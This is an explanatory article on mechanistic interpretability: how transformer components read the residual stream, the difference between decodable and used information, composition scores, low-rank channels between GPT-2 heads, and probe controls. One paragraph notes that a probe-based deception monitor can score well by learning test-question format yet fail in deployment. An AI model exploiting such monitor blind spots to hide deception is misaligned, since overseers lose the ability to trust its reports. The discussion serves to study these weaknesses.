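# Identifying what the later parts of a neural network read from its internal states

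## What it means for one part of a network to read another's output

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic steps. Each step takes a list of numbers, combines them with constants fixed by training (the weights), and produces a new list for later steps to use. The lists between the input and the final output are the network's internal states, also called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these states, and the weights that act on them, to find out how a network computes its output.

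A later part of a network usually uses much less information than is contained in the state it receives from an earlier part. A state in a language model may hold the grammatical number of the subject, the topic of the paragraph, the position in the sentence and much else, but any one later component responds to only a small part of that. So a researcher who finds a piece of information in a state does not yet know whether anything in the network depends on it.

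### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is easy to work with, each embedding has 768 numbers, and the vectors then go through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes a new vector for each token and adds it to the token's current vector.

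The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out as a plain sum:

state after layer L = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + … + attention_L + MLP_L

Whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. The usual terms come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). "Reading" from the stream means only multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" to it means only adding a vector. A writer is any component whose output is added to the stream, and a reader is any later component that takes its input from the stream, so most components are both.

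The attention part of each layer in GPT-2 small consists of 12 heads that run in parallel. A head carries information from one token position to another. It has four weight matrices, and at every position it multiplies the state h by three of them to get a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q h,  k = W_K h,  v = W_V h

To update position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position up to and including t, and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the average by the fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the stream at t. Queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, while values and outputs determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two roles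 are completely separable. For example, in "The cups on the table", the next word should be something like "are". A head could help if its query at "table" matched the key at "cups", and if its value matrix responded to the part of the state at "cups" that marks the plural.

MLPs work on each position separately. The standard form is

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time (ReLU, the original choice, replaces negative numbers with zero). Each row w of W₁ belongs to one neuron, whose activation is σ(w·h + b). The neuron then adds its own column of W₂ to the stream, in proportion to that activation. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in every layer, four for each dimension of the stream.

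After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of another. It equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so it doesn't depend on the logits of other tokens. It is also easy to trace backwards because, apart from a final rescaling, it is the dot product of the final state with a single fixed vector.

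One of two small tasks that recur in this work is subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to match the verb to its subject. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) gives the example of "the cat", which should be followed by "leaps" and not "leap". The usual test, which *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) also adopts, is whether the model gives the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

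In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, in this case "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

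Both tasks are trivial for current models, and researchers use them because they are simple. The answer is a single token, and a researcher can change one word of the prompt and know exactly how the answer should change. Researchers have also used these tasks beyond GPT-2. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies subject-verb agreement in models up to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

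### What a reader cannot detect

Suppose a reader multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and suppose somebody adds a vector v to the state. The reader now computes

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

If Wv is zero, adding v does not change the result, however large v is and whatever it represents. The directions that do change the result form the reader's read subspace. If there is only one such direction, it is called the read direction.

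How much of the residual stream a component can read depends on the shape of its weight matrix. A single neuron in GPT-2 small computes one dot product, so it responds to one direction and not to changes in the other 767 dimensions. Each attention head in that model works with vectors of 64 numbers, so its query, key and value matrices together can read at most 3 × 64 = 192 dimensions. Changes in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 576, have no direct effect on the head. Two heads in the same layer receive the same state but can respond to entirely different parts of it.

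GPT-2 rescales the state to a standard size before each reader receives it (layer normalisation), so a very large addition in a blind direction can still shrink everything else the reader receives. Blindness is also specific to one reader, so another component may respond to v and write something that the first reader does pick up.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes two more points. First, an entire MLP layer has so many neurons that their read directions can span the whole space, leaving nothing outside the span for the layer to ignore. Blindness is therefore a useful idea for a head or a neuron, but much less so for a full MLP. Second, the sum above does not imply that adding v at layer 5 simply adds v at layer 12, because every layer in between receives a changed input and, being nonlinear, may write something quite different from what it wrote before.

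### Decodable and used

A property is *decodable* from a state if a separately trained predictor, called a probe, can recover it from that state. Information in the state is *used* if changing it changes what later components compute on the kind of inputs the network normally receives.

A state can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe the simplest case, in which a state has two parts, the information is in one, and the rest of the computation takes its input only from the other. They consider this plausible. When a state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, even linear predictors are powerful, and it would not be surprising if one recovered a simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

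A toy case with three numbers makes the split exact. Suppose the state just before a verb is (h1, h2, h3). The first number carries grammatical number: +1 if the subject is plural, −1 if it is singular. The second is an exact copy of the first. The third is 0 on every sentence the network ever receives. A single reader has the weights (2, 0, 4), so it computes

y = 2·h1 + 4·h3

and y serves as the logit difference between the plural and the singular verb. A plural subject gives the state (+1, +1, 0) and y = +2. A singular subject gives (−1, −1, 0) and y = −2. No other outputs occur naturally.

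| | Plural | Singular | Reader's weight | Decodable | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | yes | yes |
| h2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | yes | no |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | no | no |

A predictor given only h2 always gets the grammatical number right, but changing h2 to −1 or 50 would not change y. Because h1 and h2 are equal in every natural state, observing the network run cannot show which one y depends on. Finding out requires inspecting the weights or running an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed.

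h3 causes the opposite trouble. It has the largest weight of the three and contributes exactly nothing to any natural output. But somebody who sets h3 to 1 in a singular sentence gets y = −2 + 4 = +2, a plural verb, through a route that no real sentence ever takes. This is a dormant pathway: computation that natural inputs never set off but an artificial change to a state can. It is the reason for the last clause in the definition of "used". Without that clause h3 would look like the most important number in the state.

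Each of the three properties here is stored in a separate number, but in a transformer each would normally be a direction spread over hundreds of numbers. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special status.

### Features, and an unused copy in a real model

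Because single numbers and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers look for *features*, which are directions in a state that each stand for one property. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a state as a short list of active features. An encoder computes z = σ(W_in h + b), where z is many times longer than h, and a decoder rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of z. Training penalises the squared error between h and its reconstruction, and forces most entries of z to be zero, either by penalising their total size or by keeping only the k largest. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it. For example, Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and one of them was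 active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for directions that also influence the model's behaviour, but they warn that many of the directions these autoencoders return may not, so in practice calling a direction a feature doesn't establish that the model uses it.

Grammatical number provides a real counterpart to h2. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, an open model with about 70 million parameters, and traced how plural information passes from noun to verb. When they removed certain plural features from the states of a plural subject, the model switched to singular verbs. The model also marks plural nouns with other features, and altering those had no effect on the verb. These other features may still do another job, such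 as helping to choose a later pronoun, so we can call a feature used or unused only with respect to a particular reader and output.

They also found that the corresponding singular features affected the verb less. Their explanation is that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. The toy h1 instead uses symmetrical values, +1 and −1.

### How far apart the two can be

Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrate the gap clearly with images in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as its tokens, to count black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes. The model gives its answer from one extra token, the CLS token, which gathers information from the patches. For each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could recover the count from a token, and whether copying that token's state from a run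 on one image into a run on another (activation patching) would change the answer.

Probes recovered the count from the final-layer object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches from one image to another did not change the model's answer. Probes on the CLS token reached about 90% by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only near the last layer. Probes recovered the count poorly from the middle-layer object patches, yet when the experimenters replaced an object's state in a one-object image with the same object's state from a two-object image, the model answered "two".

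The first half of this result is the same situation as h2, except that Huang and Chang mostly swapped one token at a time. If the model spreads the same information over many patches, replacing a single patch may do nothing even though the patches matter together. Since a network cannot use information that is absent, the second half shows that a linear probe can miss information, or that a state can carry some of the information needed for the answer without carrying the answer itself. The larger images suggest the latter, because when the source image had three objects and the target had one, copying the shared object's state raised the answer from one to two and never to three.

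*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a model built for puzzles. Linear probes recovered features of the solution with roughly 90% accuracy by the final step of the computation, but removing the directions the probes had found did about as much damage as removing random directions.

An explanation of the toy network that gave h2 a part in choosing the verb would be false, however accurately information could be decoded from h2, and editing h2 has no effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the directions that reveal a word's parent category also control the model's predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions did relatively well at both. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often readable, but the same directions affected the output only weakly. Barez and colleagues caution that even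 correctly identifying what a component uses does not guarantee control, since the rest of the network may respond to the edit in unplanned ways.

Whether the network uses the information also matters for monitoring, though this is less obvious when all someone wants is an accurate alarm. A monitor attached to h2 would be perfect on every natural sentence, but it can fail when the copy no longer matches the original. If h1 is changed to −1 and h2 stays at +1, the monitor reports a plural while the network produces a singular verb. An accurate probe may also have learned something incidental. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points to earlier work in which highly accurate probes were exploiting the format of the task. A deception monitor that had learned the layout of the test questions would score very well on the test, but it couldn't be relied on to detect deception in real use.

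Neuroscience met this problem first, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) count a pattern of brain activity as representing something only if it serves to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Many brain-imaging studies had relied on a weaker standard, which Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the "decoder's dictum": if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false. Their best example is a brain-scanning study in which a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, an early visual area, but with only 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion.

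People who study artificial networks have an advantage here because they can inspect every weight and change any state. The weights show what a component can read, while probes show what a state contains. To find out what the network uses, researchers erase a property from a state, swap in a state from another input, or delete a component's output. Gradients estimate how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in each direction, and learned features let researchers trace these influences between properties they can name. Researchers need further experiments to establish what a component does with the information it reads.

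## What the weights show a component can read

A component's weights are the same for every input, so a researcher can work out what it is able to read without running the model. This is easy in the three-number example, where the zero in the reader's weights (2, 0, 4) shows that it cannot read h2. It is harder for an attention head in GPT-2 small, which has about 200,000 weights, because the researcher has to know which matrices to multiply and how to interpret the result.

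### How one head feeds another

Elhage and colleagues merge a head's value and output matrices into one. If A_ts is the attention weight that position t gives to position s, the head adds this to the stream at t:

Σ_s A_ts W_OV h_s,  with W_OV = W_O W_V

Queries and keys merge in the same way, because the attention score depends only on their dot product:

score(t, s) = h_tᵀ W_QK h_s / √d_head,  with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

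In GPT-2 small, both merged matrices are 768 × 768, but each has rank at most 64, so its output depends on at most 64 independent directions of the state.

Now take an early head that adds a vector u_t to the stream at each position, and let g_t be everything else in the state, so that h_t = g_t + u_t. The attention score of a later head splits exactly into four terms (leaving out the square root):

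h_tᵀ W_QK h_s = g_tᵀ W_QK g_s + g_tᵀ W_QK u_s + u_tᵀ W_QK g_s + u_tᵀ W_QK u_s

The first term does not involve the early head. The early head enters the second term through the later head's keys, the third through the later head's queries, and the fourth through both. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that the fourth term's normalised size can't exceed that of the key route or the query route, so it needs no separate score. The early head can also change the later head's values, which changes the information the later head moves but not its attention pattern.

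| Route | Matrix product (later × earlier) | What it changes in the later head | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query composition | W_QKᵀ W_OV | what it searches for | inhibition head to mover head |
| Key composition | W_QK W_OV | which positions match the search | previous-token head to induction head |
| Value composition | W_OV W_OV | what it carries over | duplicate-token head to inhibition head |

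For example, suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A previous-token head has already written into the state at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". An induction head at the second "Harry" has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Potter" and raises the probability of "Potter" as the next token.

The other two examples come from the indirect-object task, where Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced the heads by experiment. In the sentence about Mary and John, a duplicate-token head marks "John" as a repeat. Inhibition heads carry that mark to the end of the sentence, where it changes a mover head's query. The mover head then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the same three-way split to choose which pathways to ablate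 in a two-layer model that performs this task.

### The composition score

To measure how well an earlier head's output fits a later head's input, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the matrix product by the sizes of its factors:

C = ‖RW‖_F / (‖R‖_F ‖W‖_F)

W is the writer's matrix, R is the reader's, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Wang extends this composition score to neurons, embeddings and the unembedding, and calls it the "coupling coefficient". For two neurons, it is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between one neuron's write vector and the other's read vector.

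For larger matrices the score is an average of such cosines. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate pieces, each of which takes in one direction, puts out one direction, and multiplies by one number, its singular value. Let p_k be the share of the reader's total squared gain that belongs to its k-th input direction, and q_l the share of the writer's that belongs to its l-th output direction. Then

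C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

where θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. The score is high when the writer's strongest output directions line up with the reader's strongest input directions.

The squared cosines between one direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the direction is random, each averages 1/d, and so does any weighted average of them, including C². The chance level is therefore E[C²] = 1/d, whatever the singular values are. In GPT-2 small, that is 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

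C measures how concentrated the fit between writer and reader is, not how much of the writer's output the reader receives. If a writer spread its output evenly over all d directions and a reader responded equally to all of them, the reader would receive all of the output, but C² would be only 1/d.

The three-number example shows how badly this can mislead. Grammatical number enters the state along the write vector (1, 1, 0), and the read vector is (2, 0, 4). Their dot product is 2 and their lengths are √2 and √20, so

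C = 2 / √40 ≈ 0.32,  C² = 0.1

Chance for three dimensions is 1/3, so the only signal that ever determines the verb scores well below chance. About a third of randomly chosen write vectors would score even lower.

The problem comes from h3, which accounts for 16/20 of the reader's squared gain but never varies. Setting its weight to zero would raise C² from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the output on any natural sentence. If the network also contained a component with the write vector (0, 0, 1) that no natural sentence activates, that component would have the highest C², 0.8.

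A score of exactly zero still proves that a component cannot affect this reader directly. A component that wrote only to h2, for example, would score 0. But a low nonzero score proves very little, because the average includes directions the model may never use, and the weights don't show which ones those are.

### Narrow channels inside heads

Elhage and colleagues first applied the score to a two-layer model with no MLPs. The only substantial links they found ran from a previous-token head to the keys of several induction heads. However, a bug in their software had reordered the matrices inside the norm, in a way that doesn't change a trace but can change a Frobenius norm. Their corrected diagram still shows the original links and adds others, including links from a second first-layer head to two of the induction heads.

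In GPT-2 small the score did much worse. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it in *Talking Heads* on pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and these did not reliably score higher than random pairs. So they used singular value decomposition to split each writing head's W_OV into 64 rank-one pieces, and scored each piece separately. One piece of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the average for its fit with the queries of mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece each. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two pieces that fitted the values of the inhibition heads. These pieces are the paper's low-rank channels, which are one-dimensional for the query route and two-dimensional for the value route.

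Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights to see whether the channels mattered. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the best-fitting piece from a single inhibition head generally cut this difference by 7–14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. When they instead kept only one piece in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 with the best-fitting pieces and to 0.04 with the pieces that had the largest singular values. The inhibition signal thus travels along directions that are not the heads' strongest, which is the same problem as with h3, but in a real model.

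A channel this narrow is easy to control. The researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its channel direction. Multiples of one sign suppressed the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the other sign suppressed the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The signal therefore encodes a name's position rather than the name itself.

The model was also given a list of objects, followed by the same list with one missing, and asked for the missing object. Setting three of these channels according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. This is good evidence that the mover head responds to these directions in more than one task, although the method isn't a usable fix because it requires knowing the answer.

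The rest of each head may still affect the output, because task scores can make a matrix look simpler than it is. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic, Mehendale and Chopra (2026, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*) could keep the test accuracy with 65 of 128 weight directions, but needed at least 122 to keep the outputs within 10%.

The method failed on key composition. Merullo and colleagues tested it on previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, which do interact, but no piece stood out. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compared whole subspaces and found high scores from 4.11 to induction heads. A likely explanation is that the signal between these heads uses many directions, because a previous-token head has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before, whereas an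 inhibition head only has to indicate "first name" or "second name". Neither group tested this explanation.

Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute the noise to the singular values, since a few strong directions can dominate C. Their projection kernel leaves out gain and sums the squared cosines between the two subspaces, so it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (identical) for heads in GPT-2 small. The two measures rank the full set of head pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. The list of strongest links therefore depends on which measure is used.

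The kernel recovered more of the known indirect-object heads, but it compares the writer with W_K alone, so it counts key directions that no query ever matches. Wang keeps the gains for this reason. Neither choice fixes the three-number example, where the kernel also gives 0.1 because the reader has only one direction.

### A map of every connection

Wang computed the coupling coefficient between each writer and every later reader in seven models: GPT-Neo-125M, three sizes of GPT-2, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 633 million candidate connections, nearly all of them between neurons. For each pair of heads, Wang also calculated how much C² would vary if one head's directions were rotated at random.

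Averaged over the query, key and value routes, 70–89% of head pairs in each trained model have scores more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5% in untrained models. Many of the trained pairs score below chance, so the later head reads unusually little of what the earlier one writes. On the value route in GPT-2 small, 65% of pairs score below chance and 25% above. In the Pythia models whose training Wang followed, the high scores appear within the first thousand steps, and most of the low ones appear only later.

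We can't tell which links matter from a result that covers most pairs. Wang compared each head pair with other pairs that had the same route and the same distance in layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links in GPT-2 small. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the linked heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their attention patterns.

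Wang tested this community on copying. The model receives 128 random tokens and then the same 128 again. Nobody can predict the first block, but a model that copies can predict the second, and in GPT-2 small the loss drops by 12.4 nats between them. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, here in natural-log units, or nats.) Wang froze the output of chosen heads at its average and measured how much of that drop disappeared:

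| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Copying removed |
|---|---|
| Whole community (30) | 94.7% |
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Community without the induction heads (25) | 72.9% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 alone | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| Random heads matched to the whole community (median) | 1.9% |

Freezing the community was likely to have some effect, since it contains the known induction heads. The 72.9% is more impressive because it comes from heads that the usual test for induction does not flag, plus one previous-token head. Freezing the last two community sets together also did far more damage than freezing either one alone (72.9% against 1.9% and 13.5%), which suggests that each can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Freezing the whole community raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the damage is fairly specific.

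The result holds up well in GPT-2 medium, where freezing a 47-head community removed 93.4% of copying, compared with 2.0% for matched controls. It is harder to judge in Pythia-2.8B, where the community includes 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and in GPT-Neo, where freezing random heads matched by layer removed 97.1% of copying. Wang treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat rather than as evidence.

### Deleting two directions

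Wang also used the map to look for directions that the whole model shares. The method gives equal weight to every head's query, key, value and output matrices and to the embedding and unembedding matrices, then finds the ten directions with the most total coupling. Copying from earlier in a text depends on position, so Wang picked the two directions that carry the most information about position relative to the token. Wang then removed those two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

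This removed 82–96% of copying in six models. Wang excluded GPT-Neo because deleting two random directions there already removes at least 60%. In Pythia-6.9B, two directions are 0.05% of the stream's width. Deleting random pairs removed at most 3% of copying. But deleting Wang's pair also raised the loss on ordinary text. The table compares Wang's pair with the two directions along which the model's middle-layer states vary most, a standard choice known as activation PCA.

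| Model | Wang's pair: copying removed | Rise in text loss (nats) | Activation PCA: copying removed | Rise in text loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | +1.6 | 87.4% | +7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | +3.4 | 88.5% | +7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | +1.3 | 86.6% | +3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | +8.1 | 42.0% | +3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | +9.7 | 78.0% | +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | +8.6 | 84.5% | +8.2 |

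A rise of 1.3 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 3.7, and a rise of 9.7 nats means it falls by a factor of about 16,000. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models have lost nearly all their ability to predict text, not just their ability to copy.

Wang calls the two directions "induction-critical", and copying does fail without them. For the Pythia models, though, the evidence doesn't show that they are specific to copying. Wang points out that removing them raises the loss on the repeated block almost to the level of the first, as expected if copying has stopped, but general damage to the model would have the same effect. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of positional information removed slightly more copying (87.9%) and did less damage (+6.5 nats) than deleting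 Wang's pair. The Pythia pairs also don't come from the weights alone, because those models have no matrix of position embeddings and Wang had to estimate one from their states.

The claim is better supported in GPT-2, where deleting Wang's pair reduces copying about as much as activation PCA does but causes much less damage. The deletion still isn't very selective. Freezing the 30-head community in GPT-2 small removed slightly more copying and raised the model's loss by 0.51 nats, so reduced copying can explain at most about a third of the 1.6-nat increase from deleting Wang's pair.

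### What the weights leave out

Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic", though the two are somewhat related. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons with a cosine of at least 0.5, where none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs have a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But correlated activity doesn't show that one neuron drives the other, and a strong connection in the weights can matter very little for a given task. Merullo and colleagues found that head 8.3 had the strongest fit of any head with the queries of mover head 9.9, a previously unreported link. Deleting the relevant piece changed their measure on the indirect-object task by less than 0.01. On other text, pushing the state along that direction raised the mover head's attention to the expected token from 9% to 12% on average,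 but the effect was inconsistent.

Normalisation also comes between writer and reader. What a reader in GPT-2 actually receives is

LN(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ(h) + β

where σ(h) is the standard deviation of the state's entries, γ and β are fixed vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Researchers can fold γ and the subtraction of the mean into the reader's weights, and β into its bias. They can't fold in σ(h), because it changes with every input. It scales everything a reader receives at one position by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which writer fits that reader best. It does affect how strong each link is on a particular input, and the uncertainty multiplies along a chain of several components.

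Rotary position encoding, which the Pythia models use, rotates queries relative to keys by an amount that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so a head has no single W_QK. Merullo and colleagues regard query and key scores as unavailable for models that use it. Wang's formula leaves the rotation out, so it is exact only for a token attending to itself.

A score for two components covers only the direct route between them. In the indirect-object task, the duplicate-token head influences the mover head through the inhibition heads, so a score for the duplicate-token head and the mover head leaves out this influence. Multiplying more matrices together can cover longer routes through values, but the number of routes grows quickly with their length. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 chains of three. Routes through an MLP have no fixed matrix because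 the effect of a neuron's input depends on whether the neuron is active.

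## What probes show about the information in a state

A component's weights don't show what information a state holds on real inputs. To find that out, researchers train probes.

### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know where GPT-2 small holds the grammatical number of the subject. The researcher runs the model on several thousand sentences whose subjects have known labels, and saves the state at one layer and one token position, such as the last token before the verb. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then fits a linear predictor to most of the saved states:

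p(label | h) = softmax(W h + b)

Training chooses W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct label. The result is the probe's accuracy on held-out states. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the network the property becomes easy to recover.

If "dogs" appears in both the training and test data, a probe can score well by memorising that "dogs" is plural. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, avoided this by testing their probes on words absent from the training set.

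A probe's accuracy also means little without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label, a probe on the plain word embeddings, or a probe on the same network with random weights. Probes on random networks often do surprisingly well, because even random weights preserve a lot of information about the input words.

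### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

A probe with many parameters may learn the task from its training labels and take little from the state except the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be a preposition. A probe can learn this only by memorising words one at a time. They defined

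selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scores 0.1 points higher than the smaller one on the real task and over 20 points higher on the random task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the information in ELMo's states. Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes, didn't reliably help.

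The right control for a probe depends on what shortcuts the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a chain of thought will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

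Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, the labels would cost −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits. But Bob has no trained probe, so the cost has to include the learning. In the online version, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode a larger block, retrain, and continue:

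L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their states)

K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, the code is short. The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the KL term is the code length needed to describe β given α.

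Code length avoids a misleading result that accuracy gives on ELMo's word-embedding layer. A large probe there scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. This is unsurprising because an embedding without context identifies the word, and therefore its random tag, but can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb. The code for the random tags was still much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173 for the real tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

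The controls can still rank layers differently. ELMo's second layer has higher selectivity than its first (31.4 against 26.0 with a linear probe), but the code for the real tags is shorter in the first (96 kilobits against 115). Selectivity can rise because word identity is harder to recover, even if part of speech is no easier to recover.

Control tasks rely on the assumption that a state cannot contain the answer to a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, although another test had suggested the opposite.

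### Whether a probe should be simple

Hewitt and Liang's results suggest using simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the state, H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it, and H_q is the cross-entropy of a probe q. Since no probe can have a cross-entropy below H(T | R), the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate of H(T | R), however complex that probe is. On this view, there is no distinction between the probe learning the task and the state encoding the property.

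The argument is valid, but Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out that it also implies the states contain no more information about parts of speech than the raw text, because a network computes its states from the sentence and processing cannot create information. If every sentence produces different states, the states contain exactly as much information as the text, and this would normally be true even of a network with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues therefore measure how much information a state adds beyond the identity of the word. The language model BERT's states added information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.

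Mutual information is the wrong measure of what later components use, because those components can't compute arbitrary functions of the state. Neurons and attention heads read the state through fixed linear maps, so a linear probe is a fair model of what either can pick out directly. A full MLP layer can compute nonlinear functions, so it may be able to use a property that only a nonlinear probe recovers. However, Barez and colleagues report that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an arbitrary causal model. They recommend starting with simple probes and treating a property with caution if only a nonlinear probe finds it.

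### A perfect probe in the three-number example

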